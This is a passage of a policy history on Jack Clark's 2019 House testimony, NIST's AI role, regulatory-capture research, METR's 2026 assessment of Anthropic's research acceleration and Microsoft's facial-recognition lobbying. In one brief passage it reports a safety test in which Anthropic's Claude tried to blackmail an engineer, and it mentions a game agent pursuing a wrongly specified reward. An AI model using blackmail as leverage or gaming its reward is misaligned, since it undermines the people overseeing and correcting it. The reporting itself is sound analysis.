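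She therefore proposed an "AI accountability tax" on companies that use AI on a large part of the US population. She calculated that the government would raise $4.4 billion a year if Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Apple and Google's parent company each paid 0.5% of their revenue. That implies combined revenue of $880 billion, which is about right for 2018. The money would pay for research and help people harmed by AI. When McNerney asked about her "5 percent" tax, she corrected the figure to 0.5%.

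McNerney also asked how the tax would work in practice. Buolamwini suggested adding it to the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill that Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, had introduced in April. The bill would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to require large companies to check their automated decision systems for bias and other risks. Buolamwini said it covered companies with revenue above $50 million and those reaching more than a million consumers or devices. Whittaker also cited the bill, as an example of a government considering impact assessments, but neither she nor Buolamwini discussed it at length.

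The tax would have removed the conflict of interest that worried Buolamwini, because a company could not withdraw the money after an unwelcome finding. It would also have funded work like hers, which gave her an interest in it. Its main weakness was that a company would pay the same however fair or unfair its AI was, and Apple would pay on every phone it sold. The Science Committee was also a poor place to ask for a tax, because the Ways and Means Committee writes tax bills in the House. The Algorithmic Accountability Act expired when that Congress ended in January 2021, and its sponsors later introduced revised versions.

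### Measurement with and without penalties

All four witnesses wanted someone other than the seller to test AI systems. Buolamwini asked NIST to report results separately for groups such as darker-skinned women. Tourassi proposed that the national laboratories test systems neutrally throughout their life, which would have brought work to her own employer. Whittaker's main proposal was for Congress to make algorithmic impact assessments compulsory. Clark mentioned these assessments as an example of the tools he wanted, but he proposed that the government bring universities and industry together to develop them.

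Clark also shared Whittaker's distrust of what companies said about AI. Whittaker told the committee that much of what people knew about it came from companies' marketing departments. Near the end of the hearing, Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, asked in what ways the country was unprepared. Clark replied that the existing data was "born out of industry, which has its own biases", and that government needed its own systems to measure the technology. His concern about bias also applied to his own evidence, some of which came from OpenAI.

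Clark and Whittaker disagreed most clearly when Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, asked how to get developers to build in safety that users might not notice. Clark suggested contests, perhaps for the least biased system, since technologists love to compete. He also wanted developers to be taught ethics and their norms to change. Whittaker said companies should be liable for the harm their systems cause, and that their most powerful people should bear the most responsibility. She argued that most developers work for large companies, so their employers' incentives shape what they build.

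Buolamwini's audits offer some support for Clark's view that measurement can change behaviour without a penalty. After her 2018 study named companies whose software did badly on darker-skinned women, those companies improved their products. But the improved products still did worst on women of colour, and Amazon responded to its own bad result by attacking the researchers. Public testing seems to work fairly well on companies willing to accept embarrassing results, but Clark had no plan for the others.

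Stevens entered into the hearing record a House resolution that she and two colleagues had introduced. It supported guidelines for the ethical development of AI and listed values such as privacy, accountability and control. The Intercept (2019) had pointed out that the resolution left "control" and "oversight" undefined and asked whether it meant self-regulation. Part of the problem was that the resolution was vague enough that both Clark and Whittaker could have supported it.

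### The growth of compute, from OpenAI to Congress

In his written testimony, Clark repeated OpenAI's figure of a 300,000-fold increase in compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, and gave the period as six years. Under Moore's law, which he described as computers doubling in capability every 18 months, compute would have increased 12-fold. At the hearing, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, spoke of a "300,000-time increase in machine-learning power" in five or six years and repeated the comparison with 12.

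The numbers are not quite consistent. Eighteen doublings multiply a quantity by about 262,000, so a 300,000-fold increase takes slightly more than 18 doublings, or about one every four months over six years. Doubling every 18 months gives four doublings in six years, or 16-fold growth, and reaches 12-fold growth in about 5.4 years.

| Doubling time | Growth in 5.4 years | Growth in 6 years |
|---|---|---|
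| 3.5 months | about 370,000-fold | about 1.6 million-fold |
| 18 months | 12-fold | 16-fold |
| 24 months | 6.5-fold | 8-fold |

The figures came from a post that OpenAI published in May 2018. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves what seems to be the original wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months since 2012. The study covered a little over five years, from AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition system, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program, and the figures roughly agree over that period. "Since 2012" probably became "six years" because OpenAI was writing in 2018. Brockman had already used both the six years and the 12-fold comparison in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, a year before Clark did.

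None of this exaggerated Clark's point. A later version of the post, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), uses a two-year doubling time for Moore's law. This lowers the comparison from 12-fold to 7-fold and makes the growth of AI compute look even more unusual. Still, OpenAI was the source each time, and AI Impacts wrote that it had not verified the calculations. No witness or member questioned the calculations at the hearing.

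The change in meaning was more serious than the rounding. OpenAI had studied selected well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time. Clark wrote of the "total amount of computational resources" going into such systems, which could be read as referring to the whole field. He was more careful when he spoke, saying "certain AI systems". Beyer's phrase "machine-learning power" suggests what the systems could do, which had improved far less than their compute had grown. On the image test Clark described, the error rate fell from about 28% to under 3% in seven years, roughly a tenfold improvement.

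Compute has since grown more slowly than it did in OpenAI's sample. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the most capable models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That means it doubled every five or six months, whereas doubling every four months would give eightfold growth a year. Clark had allowed for a slowdown, writing that the cost of so much computing could change the trend. His basic message was right, since even fourfold annual growth is far faster than Moore's law, which gives about 1.6-fold.

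### OpenAI's commercial interest

Clark wrote that companies were cautious about what they told government, partly because officials lacked the technical staff for a detailed discussion and might misunderstand what they heard and make bad policy. In a footnote, he explained that he could be blunt because OpenAI "does not deploy commercial products into the world" and so had no business that regulation prompted by his testimony could hurt.

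OpenAI sold no products in June 2019, but in March it had created a "capped-profit" company, which could take money from investors and pay them a limited return. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the original nonprofit kept control. OpenAI said it would need to spend billions of dollars in the coming years, much of it on computing. The growth Clark described to Congress was therefore a reason his employer had changed its structure.

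Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment in OpenAI on 22 July 2019, less than four weeks after the hearing. OpenAI said it planned to license some of its technology and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for bringing that technology to market. OpenAI released its first commercial product, the online interface to GPT-3, in June 2020. A law that Congress began drafting after the hearing could easily have taken effect after that release. When a witness advises on legislation, his employer's planned business therefore matters as much as its current business.

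The committee had little to alert it to OpenAI's new structure. Brockman had called OpenAI a nonprofit in his 2018 testimony. In 2019 Clark called it a "research and development company" in writing and a "technical research lab" aloud. Both descriptions were accurate, but neither explained the change. Johnson also introduced Clark as a research fellow at CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, and CSET posted his testimony on its website. No member asked how OpenAI expected to make money.

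Clark's footnote was misleading, even though the restructuring was public, because it invited legislators to trust him more on the grounds that his employer had nothing at stake. Still, he does not appear to have shaped his advice to protect a future product, since the bias tests he proposed for systems on sale would have covered OpenAI's own interface a year later. But those tests would have been a light burden compared with Whittaker's proposals for liability or compulsory assessments, and he did not propose any requirements for laboratories to meet before releasing a model.

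### What members feared from advanced AI

Some members worried more about China than about the technology itself. Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, asked what would happen if another country came to dominate AI. Clark answered that AI systems reflect the values of the people who build them, so Americans could end up living partly under the values of whichever society dominated AI. He told Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, that a country that does not help write technical standards has less control over how they change its economy. Clark cited China as a reason to invest in people who could write standards, in line with his request for NIST, whereas companies often cite it as a reason not to regulate them.

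Beyer praised the witnesses' 24 concrete recommendations but said they had left out the largest danger. He raised what he called "the Skynet question", after the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and asked what would happen when AI was running the rest of people's lives. Clark said that AI systems would become more capable and that people would eventually give them more autonomy. He wanted institutions in place before then, and argued that an agency that learned to test existing systems would be able to assess more dangerous ones later.

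When Beyer asked Buolamwini whether AI might become conscious, she said this worry could distract from "the real-world issues of dumb AI". She cited a study which found that pedestrian-detection software missed children more often than adults. Beyer agreed that this mattered but still wanted a recommendation about the long term. Clark's proposal was the only one that tried to address both concerns. It would have found the fault in the pedestrian software and built up expertise for later, though measurement alone would not have made a dangerous system safe.

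Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, was more alarmed. He said that the last time a new level of intelligence arrived on Earth, it had gone badly for the Neanderthals, and that now "we are the Neanderthal". He was not reassured that a computer has no hands, because he thought plenty of people would "give hands to the devil in return for a good stock tip". He asked what share of AI research went into detecting and preventing self-awareness and ambition in machines.

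Nobody gave Sherman a figure. Clark said OpenAI had a safety team and explained that a computer given an objective may achieve it in a way that is very harmful to people. He said researchers could instead try to have systems learn people's values. Sherman interrupted to say that he did not want to be "replaced by a really nice new form of intelligence" and wanted a tool that did not try to affect the world at all.

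Sherman and Clark were talking about different dangers. Sherman thought the threat would come from a machine that wanted to survive, and he noted that a washing machine does not mind being unplugged. Clark was describing harm that requires no such desire. The boat in OpenAI's video game caught fire because someone had rewarded the wrong thing. Clark's explanation of the problem was a good one, though Sherman did not give him time to finish it. But it did not answer Sherman's objection to building independent agents at all, even well-behaved ones.

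Clark could have told Beyer and Sherman that OpenAI was trying to build the kind of system they feared. Brockman had discussed artificial general intelligence with the committee's members in 2018. Clark mentioned in his written introduction that OpenAI sought to build "general-purpose AI systems", then limited his testimony to narrower systems already in use or close to it. That suited the hearing's subject and may have helped him find common ground with Whittaker and Buolamwini. But it left Beyer and Sherman to raise artificial general intelligence themselves, and neither asked him what OpenAI was building.

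Members could later ask Clark about specific experiments. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, published in the newsletter TheZvi, describes a hearing at which he appeared as head of policy at Anthropic. Neal Dunn, the Florida Republican who had asked about "psychopathic" AI in 2018, questioned him about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark said that safety testing might reduce such risks. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better."

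## Did the advice to measure AI become law, and did testimony cause it?

Congress gave NIST a statutory role in AI on 1 January 2021, eighteen months after Clark asked the House Science Committee for a public service to measure the technology. The law directed NIST to write voluntary guidance on AI's risks and to support ways of testing AI for bias. It did not direct anyone to test the AI systems companies were selling, which was the core of Clark's request. His testimony probably had little effect on what Congress enacted, because many others wanted the same things and some had acted before he spoke.

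### From a Senate bill to a NIST framework

Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019) with one Republican and one other Democrat on 21 May, five weeks before Clark endorsed it in June. Under the bill, NIST would have supported the "measurements and standards necessary to advance commercial development" of AI, according to the summary in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 1558*. Clark mostly wanted measurement for a different purpose, to find harmful failures. The bill would also have started a research initiative across several agencies, with a coordination office and a committee of outside advisers, as FYI's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* explains. Heinrich redrafted the bill as an amendment to that year's defence bill. The original never got out of committee, and LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* lists it as dead.

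Eddie Bernice Johnson, who had chaired Clark's June hearing, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) on 12 March 2020 with Frank Lucas, her committee's senior Republican. Congress put a version of the bill into the annual defence act. President Trump vetoed that act for unrelated reasons and Congress overrode him, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*. Members were voting on the whole defence budget, so the vote is poor evidence of what they thought about AI.

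The resulting section of the U.S. Code gives NIST some duties and many permissions.

| Clark's request in 2019 | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Keep testing AI systems on sale or in use for bias and other failures | The law requires NIST to support guidelines for bias tests, but not to test products |
| Assemble test data covering many kinds of people | The law allows NIST to produce representative data sets |
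| Write "playbooks" with universities and industry | The law requires NIST to work with public and private bodies on a voluntary risk framework within two years |
| Increase NIST's budget | The law authorizes $64 million for fiscal 2021, rising to $93.7 million for fiscal 2025 |
| Have federal agencies disclose the AI they buy and use | The NIST section has nothing on this, but an executive order of December 2020 told agencies to list many of their uses |

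The authorized sums total about $391 million over five years, but an authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in separate laws. The section gives NIST no power to demand information from a company and sets no penalty for ignoring its guidance. In August 2022, Congress also authorized NIST to build testbeds, including virtual ones, for finding weaknesses in AI systems.

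NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. Federal News Network described it as non-binding and not specific to any industry. The framework has four parts: govern (assign responsibility for AI risks), map (work out what a system is for and whom it could hurt), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). In a statement of purpose quoted in beSpacific's *NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, NIST said it wanted to give organizations of every size flexibility. Each organization therefore picks its own tests and decides how much risk to accept, and it can follow the framework faithfully without telling the public anything.

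Federal agencies did not have to follow the framework either. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed requiring them to in the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*, a bill drafted that March, more than three years after NIST published the framework.

### The AI Safety Institute and its new name

The president and the Commerce Department, rather than Congress, set up government testing of the leading models. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required NIST to write guidelines on generative AI and make testing environments available, according to NIST's list of its AI mandates. Within days the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

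This was more than Clark had asked for in 2019, because officials could examine a model before anyone could buy it. But they needed the companies' agreement, because no law required developers to give them access.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on the day he took office in January 2025. The institute remained, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department described the center as industry's main point of contact in government for testing AI. It kept the voluntary agreements and told the center to concentrate on demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also assigned the center to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, a role that fits poorly with measuring those companies' products.

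Lutnick could do this without asking Congress because the department had created the institute itself. NIST's much weaker duties under the 2021 law remained in force after the change of president. Clark had wanted a permanent public service that built up expertise over many years, but the government's most ambitious testing programme had no guarantee of lasting.

### Whether Clark's testimony caused the law

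The timing suggests that the June 2019 hearing was not a cause. Heinrich's bill had already given NIST a role in measurement. In February 2019, President Trump had signed an executive order on American leadership in AI that gave NIST 180 days to plan the government's work on technical standards. At the hearing, Jim Baird announced that the committee would write a bipartisan AI bill.

Clark first suggested NIST in April 2018, before either the order or Heinrich's bill, so he could have influenced them, though the connection is weak. Will Hurd and Robin Kelly named NIST as a potential key player after hearing Clark that year, but they sat on a different House committee, and Heinrich was a senator.

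NIST also needed little prompting. It had tested facial recognition software for years, and Joy Buolamwini's 2018 study of bias built on a data set and method that NIST had developed. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, a 2021 paper by Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University and Clark, acknowledges this debt. It also describes how NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems for differences between demographic groups and published about 1,200 pages of technical analysis. NIST did this in December 2019, a year before Congress told it to support bias testing. The main weakness was that the testing was voluntary, and Amazon, whose product Buolamwini had criticized, did not submit its software.

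Many other organizations supported the House bill. House Science Committee Democrats' *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) lists endorsements from Amazon's cloud business, IBM, the software company Workday, several trade associations, Carnegie Mellon University, the Computing Research Association and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. OpenAI is not on the list. IBM and BSA, a software trade group, singled out the risk framework for praise, and Workday was "particularly pleased" that the bill included a voluntary one. The endorsements show that these groups wanted the framework, but don't prove who thought of it.

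The framework probably owes more to NIST's earlier practice than to any witness's testimony. NIST had published a voluntary framework for cybersecurity in 2014 and another for privacy in January 2020, two months before Johnson and Lucas introduced their bill. The AI framework has the same form. Clark's "playbooks" would have been similar, and NIST issued a companion document called a Playbook, but the word is common in government.

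A better test of Clark's influence is whether Congress adopted something that he wanted and few others did. His most distinctive request was for government staff to keep testing commercial AI products, and Congress left it out. The parts that survived, such as standards, research and funding, had many supporters. The NIST section does not mention Clark's testimony, but this proves little because statutes rarely cite witnesses.

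Clark most likely helped a committee that already wanted to act, which fits the legislative subsidy model. The argument for regulatory capture is stronger for the larger companies, since Amazon and IBM sold AI products and endorsed a law that put no duties on them. But universities and safety campaigners supported it too. The strictest AI bill of the time, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, was also before a different committee, so Johnson and Lucas were not choosing between the two bills.

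### Private regulators that compete for customers

Clark's published proposals went further than his testimony. He wrote *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) with Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto who also worked with OpenAI. They argued that governments were too slow and had too few technical staff to regulate AI well, and that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. They proposed that private regulators do the job under government supervision.

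For self-driving cars, for example, the government would set a result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several private regulators. Every carmaker would have to hire one of them and obey it. The regulator would decide how to achieve the result. It might collect data from the cars, use machine learning to spot dangerous driving, and then require the carmaker to fix the software. A carmaker that found its regulator expensive or clumsy could switch to another. The government would track accidents among each regulator's customers and could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose customers' cars crashed too often.

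Competition is supposed to make regulation cheaper without making it laxer, because every regulator has to meet the same target to keep its licence. The government would also supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. Clark and Hadfield hoped that the prospect of profit would attract engineers who would never take a government job. Their example was OpenAI's safety and policy team, which could leave and become a start-up selling regulation. Clark was therefore openly describing a possible business for himself and his colleagues.

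Clark and Hadfield took seriously the objection that a regulator will go easy on the companies that pay it, and they discussed the worst precedent, credit rating agencies, at length. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's judge how risky a bond is, and since the 1970s the bonds' issuers have paid them to do it. The agencies rated Enron highly almost until it went bankrupt, and gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. In 2006 Congress gave the US financial regulator more power over the agencies but prohibited it from regulating the substance of their ratings. When errors damaged Standard & Poor's reputation, it won business back by issuing more optimistic ratings than its rivals.

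Clark and Hadfield's answer was a government supervisor with enough money and independence to punish bad regulators. This was a large concession, because they had started from the premise that governments lack the capacity to regulate AI. Their account of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes shows how easily supervision can weaken. The US aviation agency had delegated much of its safety checking to Boeing employees. One government inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work at manufacturers and reviewed the work of nine in fiscal 2014. Private regulators would at least be independent of the manufacturer, but the government would still have to check them.

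Clark and Hadfield found a more hopeful precedent in medical devices. Five countries jointly run a programme in which a manufacturer can pay one approved private auditor to check it against all five countries' standards, and officials audit the auditors. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. That growth is good evidence that manufacturers prefer one audit to five, but not that their devices became safer. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge.

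*Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to model a market in which AI companies and private regulators gradually adopt whatever strategies work best for them. If the government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe companies, the companies learn to act safely when regulators are watching closely. The regulators then catch nobody, earn nothing and stop investing in better tests. In the model, regulation works better when the government pays regulators by default and withholds the money if they miss something they should have caught. But this requires a government that can find out what the regulators missed and make every company use a regulator.

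Hadfield and Clark restated the proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), but it suits ordinary commercial AI better than the most advanced models. They had acknowledged in 2020 that two or three developers cannot support a competitive market of regulators. A government would also struggle to check whether regulators of advanced AI were meeting their targets. It can compare car accident rates because crashes are common, but if it waited to count catastrophes caused by advanced AI, it would learn too late that a regulator was bad.

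### Government monitoring of AI

In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark made a simpler proposal, that governments should continually measure AI themselves so that officials notice changes instead of convening experts after each surprise. Clark was by then at Anthropic, which he had co-founded.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor both AI already in use and AI research. Officials could, for instance, test facial recognition software continuously, because companies often update it and last year's result may no longer hold. Publishing rankings of the fairest systems, much as the Energy Star label identifies efficient appliances, would help buyers and embarrass the worst sellers. A government that had tracked research through papers, scores on standard tests and the compute behind new systems might have anticipated the spread of facial recognition and studied its biases before companies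 sold it widely.

They wanted governments to set the objectives and keep the central data, even if universities or companies did some of the work. Otherwise, they said, industry could influence the standards so much that companies would "mark their own work", which was a fairly forthright warning from someone at an AI company. They also predicted that companies would fund their own measurement schemes if governments did not act.

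The proposal's main weakness is in a footnote, where Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments should not seek access to corporate information beyond what an ordinary customer could expect. They allowed for confidential sharing about security threats, but otherwise officials would study products on sale and published research. This protects trade secrets and makes the proposal easier for companies to accept. But officials could not test unreleased models, which often include a developer's strongest ones, already in use internally.

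*The Closing Window* (2026) calls for much more. Its proposals include requiring developers to report their systems' capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and protecting whistleblowers. It argues that a company could otherwise train a catastrophically dangerous model without any official knowing it existed. It also acknowledges that standard tests often miss important capabilities, which is a problem for any monitoring scheme, however good its access.

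### Studies of company influence

The history of one recommendation cannot show how often companies get their way. Researchers find this easiest to study when an agency publishes a draft rule, collects written comments and then publishes a final version, because they can compare the changes with what each commenter wanted. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee made this comparison for more than 30 federal rules and nearly 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Their 2006 article, cited by *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how public comments bring evidence to AI regulators, found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted.

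Hearings are harder to study because there is usually no draft law to compare with the final one. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) groups the discussion at the Senate's 2023 and 2024 AI oversight hearings by theme. This method can show which ideas were discussed, but not which witness changed a senator's mind.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024, including a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics and think tank employees. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each and did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which ones mattered most.

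| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence companies had. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the form of capture that gets the most public attention. One of the three thought this made no sense in an industry where training a model could cost a billion dollars.

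The counts record how many interviewees mentioned each channel, not how much difference it made. The sample was small and chosen partly for convenience, and interviewees were responding to a ready-made list. Still, the prominence of agenda-setting matters for any proposal to measure AI, because choosing the measure is one way to set the agenda. An AI ethics researcher complained to Wei and colleagues that companies treated diversity in generated text and images as the main test of ethical AI, though the researcher thought it didn't cover even a tiny fraction of the problems AI was creating.

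Lobbying figures give some idea of the imbalance. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of federal lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of those active in 2023. The count measures effort, but a company can hire many lobbyists and still lose. It also excludes testimony, which is not lobbying under federal law.

Later research has been more critical of companies. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) mapped what they called industry interference and government complicity, and concluded that large AI companies' control of narrative and regulation was a serious threat to the rule of law. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study were more cautious, but they spoke in early 2024, when the United States had hardly any AI regulation for companies to capture.

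### Whether measurement delays binding rules

Critics fear that measuring AI will become a substitute for regulating it. A legislature that funds research into better tests can say it is dealing with AI, while companies remain free to do as they like. Hurd and Kelly's 2018 report illustrates the risk, because it called for a widely agreed standard for measuring safety before any new regulation. AI keeps changing and experts keep disagreeing, so a company could oppose almost any rule by saying that this condition has not been met.

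Technical debate also favours whoever has the most technical knowledge. The former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study said that companies prefer to fight "in the . . . technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A British policy expert said that such debates turn a political question into a specialist discipline and shut out groups with a legitimate interest in the answer.

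Whittlestone and Clark argued that measurement would make regulation faster. The European Union had just proposed a law that required companies to assess high-risk AI systems, but there was no accepted way to assess them. A rule that a hiring program must be fair is nearly useless if nobody can tell whether the program is fair. They also suggested that measurement would let governments intervene "with a lighter touch than regulation", so they were offering it both as a foundation for rules and as an alternative to them.

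The most important factor is whether the law attaches a consequence to the result. American experience so far supports the critics, since the framework that Congress ordered in 2021 was still voluntary five years later. This does not prove that measurement caused the delay, because Congress might have passed no stricter law even if nobody had mentioned measurement. But legislators could have pursued stricter law and better measurement together, by requiring companies to assess their systems with the best methods available, as Meredith Whittaker had proposed in 2019, and paying NIST to improve those methods in the meantime.

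### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outside measurement can also depend on the developer's cooperation, as an assessment of Anthropic showed in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a company whose models help build better models could advance faster than governments can respond.

METR had far more access than the ordinary customer in Whittlestone and Clark's proposal. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *An update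 on independent evaluators* (2026) described the arrangement as "employee-like access" and said that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate was based partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. Progress on this index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

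Readers could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since details of how a company sped up its research would be valuable to its rivals. A company protecting a commercial advantage would also give this reason, and both motives could be genuine.

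As an important safeguard, the agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. OpenAI's contract with the researchers who studied GPT-2 in 2019 had also let the company block publication on safety grounds, but the contract's published summary mentioned no similar right to disclose.

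METR's access did reveal information the public would otherwise have missed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, pointed out that Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference is small, but Anthropic used a factor of two as an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that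 they had already crossed the threshold.

METR was willing to criticize the company that gave it access. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. The problem in November was that outsiders had to trust METR's judgment instead of examining the evidence. People were already drawing large conclusions from the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a simple extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

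Cotra (2026) had explained in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, why this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, so they have to argue over the evidence before they can agree on a test. An evaluator that reads the evidence in private can give a verdict, but other researchers cannot find its mistakes or improve its methods.

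A government agency could reduce this problem without publishing Anthropic's secrets if it had the legal power to obtain the same evidence and let several groups of experts examine it confidentially. The 2021 law did not give NIST that power.

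## Microsoft and Washington State's facial recognition law

In 2018, while OpenAI was recommending norms and measurement to Congress, Microsoft asked for a law covering one of its own products, facial recognition software. The software measures a face, including features such as the distance between the eyes, and turns the measurements into a numerical template. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares one face with one stored template. Police usually compare a stranger's face with a whole database to identify the person, and a government with enough cameras could use the same method to track people around a city.

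In June 2018, while the US government was separating migrant children from their parents, people noticed an old Microsoft marketing post about a contract with the immigration enforcement agency. The post mentioned facial recognition, but Microsoft said the contract covered only ordinary office work such as email and document management. In July its president, Brad Smith, addressed the wider controversy in Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018). He wanted Congress to set up a bipartisan commission of experts, and listed questions for it rather than rules. He argued that one company's refusal to sell would achieve little, because governments could buy from its competitors, and thought elected officials should set the rules for companies rather than the other way round.

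By December Smith no longer wanted to wait for a commission, and he proposed specific rules in a speech at the Brookings Institution, a think tank (Brookings, 2018). In *Facial recognition*, a Microsoft post published the same day, he asked governments to start passing laws in 2019 and said the company would concentrate on selected states. He feared that without a law, "a commercial race to the bottom" would force companies to choose between acting responsibly and winning customers.

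OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-2, but Smith's solution was to bind everyone by law. Microsoft had already turned down some customers on human rights grounds, so it had a reason to want its competitors under the same rules. It also had a commercial reason to want public testing. Smith wrote that in the latest NIST evaluation, Microsoft's algorithms were consistently the most accurate, or nearly so, of the 127 tested.

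### The rules Microsoft proposed

Microsoft wanted vendors to explain their systems' abilities and limits in plain language and to let independent parties test the systems for accuracy and bias. Vendors of online services would provide an application programming interface (API) so that testers' software could submit images and collect results. Trained people would review a system's results before anyone used them to make a decision with serious consequences. Users of the software would remain subject to existing discrimination law.

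A shop that used facial recognition on its customers would have to put up a clear notice, and anyone who then walked in would count as having consented. This is weak consent, particularly if every supermarket in town has the same sign. Smith acknowledged that European law went further, but preferred to start with a small step.

Police would need a court order, or an emergency that threatened death or serious injury, to conduct "ongoing surveillance of specified individuals in public spaces". The rule addressed Smith's greatest fear, a government that follows people everywhere. But it did not cover ordinary police searches, in which an officer compares one photograph of a suspect with those in a database.

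Microsoft also adopted six voluntary principles. One was not to deploy facial recognition where the company believed it would endanger democratic freedoms, which left Microsoft to decide what counted as a danger.

Amazon took a milder position. Michael Punke, a policy executive at its cloud business who had disputed Joy Buolamwini's findings of bias, published five guidelines for legislators in February 2019. He called for obeying existing law, human review of matches in police work, police openness about their methods, and public notices. He also recommended that police rely only on matches with a confidence score of at least 99%. Unlike Microsoft, Amazon did not propose requiring court orders for surveillance or requiring vendors to let outsiders test their systems. It said it supported "standardized testing", according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Advocates For Washington State AI Regulation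 Bill*. Smith compared opposing outside tests to "an automobile company objecting to testing of airbags".

### The failed privacy bill of 2019

Washington, Microsoft's home state, took up many of these ideas in January 2019 in a broad privacy bill, SB 5376. Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5376* (2019) shows that the committee's version went beyond Microsoft's plan by requiring businesses to get consent before using facial recognition in places open to the public. The state could seek penalties of up to $7,500 for each intentional violation, but consumers could not sue. Julie Brill, Microsoft's chief privacy officer, testified in favour of the bill.

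The Senate passed the bill 46 to 1, but House members of both parties thought it too weak. A House committee kept it alive by cutting it down to little more than its title while negotiations continued in private. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), only Microsoft, Amazon, the cable company Comcast and the state's main business association were invited to the negotiations. GeekWire's *Washington state's data privacy bill* (2019) quoted the ACLU's Shankar Narayan as saying that technology companies had "an outsized influence on this conversation". The negotiators missed the April deadline, and the bill died.

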